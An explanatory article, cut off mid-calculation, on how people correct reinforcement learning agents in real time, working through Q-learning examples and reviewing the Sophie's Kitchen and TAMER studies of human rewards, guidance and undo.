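# Correcting a reinforcement learning agent in real time: direct policy change, negative rewards and positive reinforcement

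## How a reinforcement learning agent learns and how a user can correct it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. Usually a designer defines the reward beforehand and leaves the agent to practise, sometimes for millions of steps. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a person who watches and steps in while the agent is learning or at work. That person may want to speed up the learning or may dislike the behaviour the designer's reward has produced. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, name Cobot, a software agent whose rewards came from many users together, as one of the first systems of this kind.

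Companies that build chatbots use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people typically compare two finished answers and pick the better one. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, consider such comparisons a very limited way to give feedback, and want systems that also accept demonstrations, corrections and comments. A person correcting an agent in real time instead reacts to one thing the agent has just done or is about to do, and wants the correction to take effect during the session.

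A user can correct the agent by directly changing what it does, penalising what it did, or rewarding the behaviour they want. The speed and side effects of each method depend on where it enters the learning algorithm.

### States, actions and Q-values

For a delivery robot in a hospital, the state is the situation as its sensors detect it, such as "at the junction outside the ward, carrying a parcel". Its actions are the moves it can make in that state, in this case going left, waiting or going right. The task reward is a number that the designer's program gives after each action, high for a quick delivery and low for a slow one. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. It can specify a single action or give each action a probability, such as a 90% chance of going left.

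Most deliveries take many moves, so the robot has to weigh later rewards against immediate ones. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives one step later counts as 0.9, and two steps later as 0.81. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward, discounted in this way, from taking action a in state s. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to take the action with the highest one. But it starts without accurate Q-values and can improve them only by acting. If it always took the action that looked best so far, it might never find a better one, so it also explores. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε.

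Q-learning, a standard algorithm, revises one Q-value after every action. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, write the update as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state that followed, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available there. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update. Suppose a move has a Q-value of 0.5, earns no reward itself, and leads to a state whose best action has a Q-value of 1.0. If γ is 0.9, the reward plus the discounted future value is 0 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, so the error is 0.4, and a learning rate of 0.3 raises the Q-value to 0.62. Updates like this spread the value of a reward backwards from the state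 where the agent earned it to the states that led there.

An on-policy method, such as SARSA, estimates how well the agent does under the policy it is following, including its exploratory moves. An off-policy method, such as Q-learning, estimates how well a different policy would do, regardless of who or what chose the actions it learns from. For Q-learning, that policy is the one that always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

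Some agents store no Q-values. A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, raising those that preceded high rewards. An actor-critic method does the same, but compares each result with a separate value estimate. It makes an action more likely if the result was better than the estimate and less likely if it was worse. Users can correct these agents in the same three ways, but the arithmetic is easiest to follow in Q-learning.

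### The three channels and where they enter

A direct policy change alters the agent's choice of action without using a reward. The user can override a single move, tell the agent which action to take (action advice), take control for a while (a takeover), or add a lasting rule (a policy patch), such as "never turn left at this junction after ten at night". A negative reward is a number below zero given for something the agent did, which makes the agent less likely to do it again. Positive reinforcement means rewarding wanted behaviour, or steps towards it, so that the agent repeats it.

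Praise and blame for behaviour are both evaluative feedback, which does not show the agent what to do instead. Najar and Chetouani point out that an agent given only this feedback must still try different actions until it finds the right one, although it can stop searching once it is praised. *CueLearner* (2025) uses a compromise called relative feedback, in which the user picks from a few options how the action should have differed and need not know the best action. A guidance message gives more direction by pointing the agent to an object or action before it acts, and it carries no reward.

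Arzate Cruz and Igarashi sort interactive systems by which part of the algorithm the user's signal changes. The four main parts are the reward function, the policy, the exploration process and the value function. Negative and positive rewards both change the reward function. Most commonly, the program adds the user's reward to the task reward and learns from the sum, though some systems use the user's rewards alone. The update above then changes the Q-values.

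Direct policy change acts on the policy if the user's advice rewrites the rule itself, and on the exploration process if the advice only determines what the agent tries this time. Guidance messages also act on exploration. A designer can also modify the value function directly, for instance by blending the agent's values with values derived from a person's demonstrations. Of the 22 rows in the survey's table of selected systems, eight fall under the reward function, eight under exploration, and three each under policy and value function.

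How long a direct correction lasts depends a good deal on whether it changes the policy or only the exploration. In the weakest form, which Najar and Chetouani call "decision biasing", the agent performs the user's action, but the correction itself changes none of the agent's internal variables. The agent learns only from the consequences of that action. The names of methods are a poor guide to what a correction changes, so it is safer to check which quantity in the algorithm the signal changes. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), for example, uses "policy shaping" both for the whole family of methods and for one member of it.

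### Why the user's signal arrives late

A task reward comes with a time stamp that ties it to an action, but a person's feedback arrives late because they have to see the move, judge it and press a button. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) gives a typical lag of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, during which an agent that acts ten times a second takes two to eight actions. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also note that the signal may refer to one state or to a whole sequence of them. For example, a "bad" at the end of a clumsy turn probably covers the whole turn. Working out which actions deserve the praise or blame is the credit assignment problem.

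One remedy is to assume a fixed delay between action and feedback. The algorithm in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* credits each signal to the action taken a set number of steps earlier, and uses eligibility traces, fading records of recent actions, to pass some of the signal on to older ones. *GUIDE* (2024), whose users rate the agent continuously by hovering a mouse over a window, also assumes a constant delay, though it notes that studies disagree about how long the delay is.

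Other methods divide the signal among several recent actions. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes one that gives each action a share equal to the probability that the user was reacting to it. If the user's reaction time is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, an action that lasted from 0.4 to 0.2 seconds before the signal gets a third of the credit. A designer can also make the agent pause at every step until the user has had time to respond, which avoids the problem but slows everything down.

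*DQN-TAMER* (2018) found that delayed feedback could harm learning, not just go to waste, when existing algorithms treated it as immediate. The paper's new algorithm, which models the delay as random, succeeded even when the actual delays followed a different distribution from the one it assumed. However, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite an experiment with another algorithm, Deep TAMER, in which a small change in the assumed timing had a large effect on performance. The two findings are not easy to reconcile. The algorithms and tasks both differed, so tolerance to wrong timing assumptions should probably be measured for each system.

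An override mostly avoids the credit problem because it specifies which action it applies to. But the user has to intervene before or during the move, and in a fast-changing task there may not be enough time.

### One junction, three corrections

Suppose the hospital robot's choice at the junction ends the run, so there is no next state and the γ term is zero. Its Q-values are 1.0 for left, 0.65 for wait and 0.6 for right, which equal the true task rewards. Left is the quickest way to deliver the parcel, but it passes a ward full of sleeping patients, which the designer's reward ignores. The user wants the robot to go right. The learning rate is 0.3.

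When the user overrides the robot and forces it right, it collects 0.6. It expected 0.6, so the error is zero and no Q-value changes. On the next visit without the user, it goes left again. An override can teach the agent something when its estimates are wrong. If right had a Q-value of 0.2 and a true reward of 1.2, five forced tries would raise its Q-value above left's. But the robot in the example is not mistaken about anything it can measure. The designer's reward differs from what the user wants, and more experience with right will not change that. A policy patch would keep the robot out of the left corridor only while the patch stays in place.

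Suppose the user instead gives a penalty of −1 for every action other than right. When the agent chooses left, the penalty cancels the task reward of 1.0, and the update moves left's Q-value towards zero.

| Visit | Action | User's signal | Left | Wait | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 1 | left | −1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 2 | left | −1 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 3 | wait | −1 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
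| 4 | right | none | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Later, exploring | left | none | 0.643 | 0.35 | 0.6 |

After two penalties, the robot stops choosing left and starts waiting, which the user did not ask for. It chooses right only after a third penalty. With more actions to choose from, the user might have to penalize several more alternatives, one after another.

If the penalties then stop, the agent needs to choose left at random only once to earn the full reward of 1.0, which raises the Q-value to 0.643 and brings the fault back. With ε at 10% and three actions, this happens about once in 30 visits, so the user may well have stopped watching by then, believing the fault was fixed.

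The size of the penalty matters too. At −0.3, the value of left would settle at 0.7 and remain the highest, however often the user pressed the button. Only a penalty of more than 0.4 would bring left below right, and an untrained user has no way of knowing that. The algorithm treats the user's "don't do this" as a 0.3 reduction in value. Researchers disagree about how precise users' feedback should be. *DQN-TAMER* favours a plain good-or-bad signal on the grounds that people find fine-grained scores difficult, while *GUIDE* favours continuous scores on the grounds that they capture more nuance.

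Positive reinforcement needs fewer signals. The first reward of +1 for going right raises that action's Q-value to 0.9, and the second raises it to 1.11, above the Q-value of going left. But the user can reward the robot for going right only after it does so, and the robot prefers left. It goes right only when it makes a random move in that direction, which has a probability of one in thirty per visit, so two tries take about 60 visits on average. If the user can also steer the robot right, two visits are enough.

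That gap is consistent with Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's judgment that guiding exploration is the most effective use of human feedback for both performance and user experience, though much of their evidence comes from small simulated worlds. They add that, to head for a state or object the user indicates, the agent needs a model of its environment to predict which actions lead there.

Neither the rewarded habit nor the penalised one is permanent, and the rewarded one fades sooner. Once the rewards stop, the next visit to right earns 0.6, its Q-value drops from 1.11 to 0.957, and left again has the highest Q-value. The effect of the penalties lasted longer because the robot avoided left and so rarely collected the evidence that would raise left's Q-value.

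Designers can work around this. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes how the GUIDE system adds users' live scores, from −1 to 1, to sparse task rewards while training a reward model to predict those scores. When the user leaves, the model supplies the scores, and the correction lasts as long as its predictions stay accurate.

The agent can also keep the user's judgements separate from the Q-values. In action biasing, one of the methods Najar and Chetouani review, the agent adds a weighted estimate of the user's reward to each Q-value only when it chooses an action. At full weight, and with a perfect record of the user's signals, one "bad" cuts the score for left to 0 and another cuts the score for wait to −0.35, so the robot goes right after two signals. Trying left while exploring no longer undoes the correction. However, as the weight normally decays over time, the old preference returns.

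*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the well-known guarantee that extra rewards will not change which policy is optimal if they are the discounted difference of a potential, meaning a fixed number assigned to each state. Such rewards are useful for speeding up an agent whose task reward is right. They don't help at the junction, where the user needs the optimal policy to change, because all three choices end the run and would receive the same bonus.

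Finally, few real junctions are isolated, so correcting the robot at one can also change the value of the actions that lead there. Suppose a corridor leads to this junction and γ is 0.9, so entering the corridor has a value of 0.9. Once the three penalties propagate back, that value falls to 0.54, and the robot may avoid the junction altogether by taking a detour with a value of 0.7. With the two rewards instead, the value rises to about 1.0, which makes the junction more attractive than the task warrants and can start a reward loop, a cycle of actions that keeps collecting the user's rewards without finishing the task. Under constant overrides, Q-learning keeps the corridor's value at 0.9, as if the robot could still turn left at the end. SARSA would lower it to 0.54, provided the program records the forced move as the robot's next action.

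## Sophie's Kitchen: users who rewarded what they wanted next

The junction example assumed that a user rewards an action after the robot has taken it. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested that assumption at the MIT Media Lab by letting people train an agent using only a reward signal. Many players used rewards to ask for the next action, but the learning algorithm could not recognise these requests. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), describes the same experiment and several follow-ups, in which she changed the algorithm to suit what people were doing.

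### The game and its players

In the computer game Sophie's Kitchen, an agent named Sophie has to learn to bake a cake. She stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. She can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and she can hold only one object at a time. To bake the cake, she must put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz lists one working sequence of 28 actions.

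The game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. A disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven, gives a task reward of −1, ends the trial and sends everything back to the shelf. Every other state short of the goal gives −0.04, to encourage short sequences. The agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. With this discounting, a reward of 1 for the finished cake is worth only about 0.0004 at the first of 28 actions, so the task reward gives the agent almost no help with its opening moves, and it has to learn them mostly from the player's rewards.

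The player sends a reward by dragging the mouse, up for a green (positive) message or down for a red (negative) one, and releasing the button. The length of the drag sets the size of the reward, between −1 and +1. The agent pauses briefly after each action to allow for a reward, then carries on. The player can also click on an object while sending a reward, to show what the reward is about. The learning algorithm ignores these clicks and applies every reward to the last action. The researchers included them to see what people were trying to communicate.

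Eighteen people played in the lab. The researchers told them they could send Sophie only feedback, not instructions, and paid them $5 to $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone at the end. The paper calls the players untrained, but they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, with a wide spread, so some probably knew a fair amount about it. All but one succeeded. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen*, a short account of the project, the time they needed depended greatly on their teaching strategies.

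### Rewards for actions that had not happened yet

If players had used object clicks as feedback, the clicks should have landed on the object Sophie had just used, but for eight of the 18 players, fewer than half did. Fifteen of the 18 also rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing the shelf. The game starts with an empty bowl there, so these players almost certainly meant "pick that up". In interviews, many players said they had used the clicks to show which object they wanted next, or had tried to until it seemed not to work.

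The count of 15 users shows how common the impulse was, but it doesn't measure what share of the rewards came from it. The interface may also have encouraged the impulse, because the instructions described clicking an object as a way to tell Sophie "this is what I'm talking about", which could refer to a future action as easily as a past one. Still, a plain reward button would not have removed the impulse, only made a request for the bowl look the same as praise for turning towards the shelf.

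The Q-learning update credits such a reward to Sophie's most recent action. Suppose Sophie turns from the table to the shelf with empty hands, all the Q-values are zero, and the player clicks on the bowl and sends +1. Leaving out the 0.04 charge, the Q-value of the turn rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The Q-value of picking up the bowl stays at zero, the same as for picking up the eggs or turning away again. The agent is now more likely to face the shelf but no more likely to pick up the bowl once it does. If the message arrives after Sophie has begun another move, that move gets the credit, even if it is picking up the eggs.

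Repeating the request can make things worse. If Sophie turns away and back, and the player asks for the bowl each time, every round trip earns another +1. If this reward loop continued indefinitely, the Q-value of turning to the shelf would approach 1/(1 − 0.75²), or about 2.3, well above a reward of 1 for the cake. Most players would presumably give up long before the Q-value got that high.

The standard methods for handling late feedback don't help with anticipatory rewards, because they assign credit to earlier actions. An anticipatory reward is meant for an action the agent has not taken yet and may not take next.

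Many players noticed that clicking on an object had no special effect and stopped doing it, but they kept giving rewards. They sent 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire. Players said they gave more rewards once they saw that their feedback was helping. With Q-learning, the improvement often becomes visible only when the agent restarts after a failure. This delay is unfortunate because early rewards help the algorithm more than late ones. The rise may be peculiar to this game, since *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* cites several studies in which trainers gave less feedback as learning went on.

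### A separate button for guidance

Thomaz responded by giving these requests a button of their own. In the modified game, a right-click on an object draws a yellow square around it and sends a guidance message. The left button still sends rewards, but players can no longer attach them to objects. The new algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The agent waits 1.5 seconds for a guidance message.
2. If the player marks an object, the agent chooses at random among the available actions that involve that object, whatever their Q-values.
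3. If no message comes, the agent chooses as before, favouring actions with high Q-values.
4. The agent carries out the action and leaves a slight delay for a reward.
5. The program updates the Q-value of that action with the reward, using the ordinary Q-learning rule.

At the start of the game, Sophie has seven possible actions: picking up any of the five objects, or turning left or right. Marking the bowl leaves only the action of picking it up, so the player no longer has to wait for Sophie to choose it with a one-in-seven chance. A +1 sent afterwards raises the Q-value of that action to 0.3.

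Guidance therefore gives the player something to reward, as steering did for the user of the hospital robot, but the guidance message itself doesn't change any Q-value. Guidance is also imprecise. When Sophie is holding the bowl next to the tray, marking the bowl could lead the agent to pour out the batter or put the bowl down, and it picks one at random. The player also cannot ask the agent to turn, because turning involves no object.

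To estimate the best possible effect of guidance, Thomaz trained 20 agents herself, ten with guidance and ten without. She shortened the task, for example by leaving out the stirring. She rewarded or penalised every action and, in the guidance sessions, marked the object she wanted at every opportunity. She then recruited 11 new players to use both buttons and compared them with 17 who had played with rewards alone.

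| Average per training session | Players, rewards only | Players, with guidance | Expert, rewards only | Expert, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 28.5 | 14.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Actions | 816 | 368 | 151.5 | 92.6 |
| Failed trials | 18.9 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Failed trials before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 43.5 | 25.9 |

Ordinary players saved 49% of the trials and 55% of the actions, against 30% and 39% for the expert. With guidance, their agents also spent 72% of the time in states on a reasonably direct path to the cake, up from 60%. A path counted as reasonably direct if it had no cycles and was at most a quarter longer than the shortest path.

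These differences are too large to put down to chance, but it is less clear that guidance caused all of them. The 28 players were not randomly assigned to the two versions. Eleven later recruits played the guided version, and 17 people, apparently the successful players from the first study, had played the other. The groups may have differed in their experience with machine learning, which varied a lot in the first study. Besides the yellow square, the guided version had a 1.5-second pause, which gave players longer to think and could also have improved their rewards. If the 17 did come from the first study, they had been able to click on objects, and the program had misapplied some of their rewards as a result. Removing that source of error may account for part of the improvement.

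The expert sessions avoid most of these problems because the same person followed the same protocol throughout. But she had also designed the system and hoped for a particular result. Given both comparisons, guidance likely helps substantially, but on its own it probably reduces the number of trials by less than half.

Guidance reduced the number of failures ordinary players had while training the agent, but by less than it reduced the number of trials, so a given trial was no safer. About 66% of trials failed without guidance and 81% with it. If every trial that didn't fail ended in a cake, only about half of the 14 trials saved were failures, and the rest were successes that guided players didn't need to repeat. The expert's failure rate did fall with guidance, from 69% to 51%, perhaps because she marked an object whenever she could.

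The results are also in actions rather than minutes. Pausing for 1.5 seconds before each of 368 actions adds about nine minutes. With that delay, guidance saves the player time only if an action in the original version took more than about 1.2 seconds. That seems likely, because the game animated each action and then waited for a reward.

Later researchers gave the user even more control over what the agent tries. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a variation by Suay and colleagues in which the user points out a goal state and the agent favours actions that lead there. This variation worked best and needed the least feedback when the user gave only guidance. In *Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) compared Thomaz and Breazeal's method with one that gives the user full control of the robot's actions, and found that full control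 was faster and safer.

### Gaze and the timing of guidance

Players cannot see Q-values, so they have to guess when the agent needs help. Thomaz tried to show them by having Sophie look at objects before acting. In this version, the program finds the actions whose Q-values are highest or close to it, and Sophie looks for one second at the object each of them involves. Sophie glances at one object and acts if one action's Q-value is clearly the highest, but looks from one object to another for several seconds if several actions have similar Q-values.

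She put the game on the web and compared players who saw this behaviour with players who did not. Both groups could send guidance. With the gaze, 48% of guidance messages came when Sophie had three or more roughly equal options, compared with 36% without it. The share that came when Sophie had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because moments with exactly three options count in both categories.)

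So players gave somewhat more of their help when the agent was undecided. They may have been responding to the gaze, but they also had more time, because looking at four objects takes four seconds, while the version without gaze always waited a fixed time. Thomaz intended the gaze both to invite guidance and to leave time for it, and the comparison can't separate those effects. A version that paused for just as long without moving Sophie's head would have separated them. The comparison also measures when people gave guidance, and better-timed guidance doesn't necessarily speed up learning.

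### More praise than blame

The first study found a second mismatch between people and the algorithm. On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues initially attributed this to Sophie's improvement, since a better agent earns more praise. But most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly.

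They offered two explanations. Players may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a human pupil, and several said in interviews that they thought praise worked better. Or players may have stopped penalising because it seemed to have no effect. A penalty lowers a Q-value, which the player can't see, and any change in behaviour appears only when Sophie returns to the same state.

Players who give mostly positive rewards can undermine the task reward. At 0.77 rewards per action, about 70% of them positive, a player who always gave full-size rewards would add a net of roughly 0.3 per action. The penalty for each extra step is only 0.04, so even rewards of about 0.13 would cancel it, and an agent trained this way gains little by finishing the task. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise notes that the positive bias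 leads agents to favour the person's rewards over the environment's.

Some evidence supports the idea that players were offering encouragement. MacQuarrie (2012), a student's summary of a 2008 journal article by Thomaz and Breazeal, describes another version of the game in which players could aim a reward at Sophie directly instead of at the world in general. In that version, the amounts of praise and blame evened out. We would expect this if players had been using the ordinary reward for encouragement because they had no other way to give it, though the summary reports only the direction of the effect.

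### Undoing the last action

The other explanation, that penalties seemed to do nothing, suggests making the agent react to them visibly. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, argue that negative feedback is about both the past and what the agent should do next. An agent praised for an action only needs to repeat it when the occasion arises. But somebody who says "no" as Sophie carries the eggs to the oven wants something to change immediately.

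The undo version of the game has no guidance button. A penalty still lowers the Q-value of the last action. If the penalty is stronger than −0.25 and the action is reversible, the agent also reverses it on the next move. For example, it turns right after turning left, or puts down an object it has just picked up. Using one object on another, such as eggs on flour, can't be reversed. A weaker penalty, such as −0.2, only changes the Q-value. A penalty can therefore combine a negative reward with a direct policy change that lasts for one move.

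Thomaz put this version and the ordinary one on the web, where 97 non-experts each played one of them. They trained Sophie for as long as they liked, then pressed a button to test the agent. Their score depended on how many actions Sophie took to bake the cake alone.

| Average per training session | Ordinary penalties | Penalties with undo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed trials | 6.9 | 4.4 | 37% |
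| Failed trials before the first success | 6.4 | 3.9 | 40% |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 | 21% |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 | 12% |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | 13% |

This comparison is more convincing than the one for guidance because both groups played over the web. All the differences are statistically significant except the 12% reduction in the total number of actions, which could be due to chance (p = 0.095) because that number varied so much between players.

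Undo reduced failures far more than it reduced work, which makes sense because it takes Sophie back a step when the player sees a disaster coming. It can't reverse the disaster itself, because a disaster ends the trial. With an ordinary penalty, the agent learns that turning to the oven with the eggs was a mistake, but it is still at the oven with the eggs and has to choose its next action from there. The lesson helps on the next visit but may come too late to prevent a disaster on this one.

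A robot can also respond to a "no" by waiting for more instruction instead of reversing its last action. Thomaz also worked with Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learned from spoken instructions how to do tasks such as switching on a row of buttons. When its teacher said "not quite" after a demonstration, Leonardo stayed where it was and waited for the teacher to talk it through the missing steps. It then treated the completed sequence as a new example of the task. Waiting works if the robot has done too little, and undoing works if it has done something wrong, but a penalty alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Thomaz concludes that a learning agent will probably need both responses. Choosing between them would depend on other information, such as whether a person is there to continue the lesson.

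### What later studies found about the positive bias

According to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone later confirmed the bias towards praise with TAMER, a system that learns from praise and blame alone. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) reports that in that work, 17% of the people training an agent to play Tetris kept giving it positive feedback although it was playing terribly.

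*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* suggests another reason users may have praised Sophie. Its participants watched a virtual dog walk between tiles and rated each move. They tended to rate the same behaviour positively if the dog had done badly in earlier episodes, and negatively if it had done all right or well. Sophie's early mistakes may likewise have led to some of the praise, since any sensible move was an improvement. The same player might have been harsher on an agent that started out competent and then stopped improving.

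Eggers and colleagues showed 14 participants recordings of a robot arm trying to put a soft toy in its place, and asked them to press one key for good and another for bad. Each participant saw two successful and two failed attempts by a robot with a plain face, and the same mix by one with large, low-set eyes, which participants found cuter. Praise outnumbered blame by 1.71 to 1 for the plain robot and 2.65 to 1 for the cute one. The effect of cuteness is uncertain (p = 0.061), and the ratios varied widely between people in this small sample. But improvement during training can't explain the surplus of praise, because the robots were recorded and not being trained. Some of the praise may have been deserved, since failed attempts can contain good moves. Still, several participants seemed to sympathise with both robots, and one remarked that the robot "is trying his best". This fits the encouragement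 explanation better than the idea that people give up on penalties.

One response would be to stop accepting praise. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* argues for this on the grounds that an agent that receives no positive feedback cannot get caught in a reward loop. But people use praise and blame for different purposes, so ignoring praise discards information that the agent may need for complex tasks. The survey does not settle whether agents should do so. It is also unclear whether people who tell an agent what to do show a comparable bias, which nobody had tested for as of 2020, according to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*.

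## TAMER: training by praise and blame alone

Sophie learned from both the player's rewards and the game's task reward. *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) removed the task reward, so only the user's praise and blame define what the agent should do. Q-learning chooses actions to maximize immediate and future reward, whereas a TAMER agent learns to predict how the user would rate each action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating.

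### How the agent learns

The user watches the agent and presses one key for good and another for bad. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe a loop that runs once per time step:

1. The program checks whether the user has sent a signal since the last step.
2. If so, it divides the signal among the recent actions according to how likely the user was to be reacting to each one.
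3. The program compares the signal with what its model predicted for that mix of actions, and corrects the model by a fraction of the error.
4. The model predicts the user's reward for each action the agent could take now.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the user gives a +1 when all the predictions are zero, so the error is 1, and the program assigns two-thirds of the credit to one action and one-third to the action before it. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a separate entry in the model for each action, the prediction for the later action rises by 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 and the prediction for the earlier one by 0.1. If the user meant to praise only one of them, the other gets undeserved credit, which later signals should correct. In larger tasks, the model represents situations by their features, so feedback on one situation also changes the predictions for similar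 ones.

When the user gives no feedback, the model doesn't change, because the user may have looked away or may be satisfied. The agent doesn't usually need random exploration. Blame lowers the model's prediction for a bad action until another action's prediction is higher, and the agent then tries that one. This works less well if the user doesn't know about the best action.

At the hospital junction, a TAMER robot would start with predictions of zero for left, wait and right. If it tried left and then wait, one "bad" for each would be enough to make it go right. This correction would also last after the user left, because a TAMER robot doesn't learn from the task reward that made the Q-learning robot relapse. But the user has to teach it the whole job of delivering parcels, not just the exception at the junction.

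### Early results on learning speed

Knox and Stone asked nine people to train agents to play Tetris, in which the player stacks falling pieces and clears lines by filling them. Each action was the final placement of a piece, and the agent took less than one action per second so that the trainers could judge each placement. At least a quarter of the trainers couldn't program, and the researchers told none of them how the algorithm worked. After two practice runs, each person trained a new agent. Knox and Stone compared these agents with published programs that had learned without a trainer.

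| Method | Lines per game by game 3 | Best lines per game | Games needed for best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned much faster but stopped improving very early. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The genetic algorithm learned nothing in its first 500 games, but it eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER.

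The table probably overstates the speed advantage. One version of the relational method cleared about 42 lines by its third game, but its designers rejected that version because it had lost the skill by the fifth. The three-game count also excludes the two practice runs, in which the trainers themselves were learning.

In the second task, Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top of one. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate single actions, so the program spreads each signal over several actions. Nineteen people trained agents for this task. On average, their agents did better than a SARSA agent tuned to learn within three episodes. They also did better than a SARSA agent tuned over 20 episodes for the first five episodes, and about equally well after that. The agents of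 the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the SARSA agent tuned over 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15, though four people are too few to establish much.

These trainers had more preparation than most users would get, and the researchers announced high scores to encourage competition. When Knox, Taylor and Stone later gave Mountain Car to less prepared first-semester computer science students, in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, the students' TAMER agents did noticeably worse during training. Their results seemed to improve when the researchers started telling them to give feedback often. The instructions also warned them not to reward an action that hadn't happened yet, the habit that had misled Sophie. So people can train a TAMER agent without knowing how it works,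 but they seem to need some practice and coaching.

### Blame for an action the robot has only announced

Training a physical robot introduces other ways to misread feedback. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to teach Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot, five ways of moving in relation to an object the trainer could carry, including going up to it, keeping a conversational distance from it and turning away from it. The model used only the distance and angle to the object, and the robot could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still.

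The first behaviour took 27 minutes of active training, and the other four took between 5 and 10 minutes each. The algorithm was the same every time, so the feedback alone determined which behaviour the robot learned. Knox was the only trainer, so these times are weak evidence of how long untrained users would need.

Even he had sessions that failed, most often because the cameras lost track of the object. Knox was then judging Nexi's moves by where the object was, while the robot was acting on where the cameras had last detected it, so the program recorded his feedback against the wrong situation. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and the remaining four behaviours then succeeded in consecutive sessions.

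A robot's mistakes also waste time, because it has to travel back after a bad move. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, therefore let the trainer judge an action before the robot takes it. While Nexi carries out one action, it speaks the name of the next, such as "left". Two extra buttons let the trainer praise or blame the announced action. The program attaches this feedback to that action and the state in which it expects the robot to take it, then adds it to the same training data as ordinary feedback. Blame lowers the predicted reward for turning left there. If the prediction falls far enough before the current action ends, the robot chooses something else, so it can learn to avoid a collision without ever having one.

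This gives users a proper way to send some of the anticipatory feedback that Sophie's players were giving. But Nexi's trainer can only approve or reject what the robot proposes, while Sophie's players could use the guidance button to point to what they wanted next. The warning is also a negative reward and doesn't override the robot's choice, so the robot may still turn left if the blame is too weak or too late. The system was a prototype, and Knox and colleagues had not yet compared training with and without the extra buttons, so their report doesn't show how much time the warnings save or how much damage they prevent.

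### Why TAMER ignores the future

Choosing the action with the highest predicted immediate reward amounts to using a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that a user's signal already reflects the action's long-term consequences, which makes it more like a Q-value than a task reward. For example, someone who blames Sophie for carrying the eggs towards the oven is thinking about what will happen next. An agent that also added up future praise would count those consequences twice.

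Adding up future praise can also create a reward loop. Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal that ends the episode. The user gives +1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent can then earn:

- by walking to the goal, 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97
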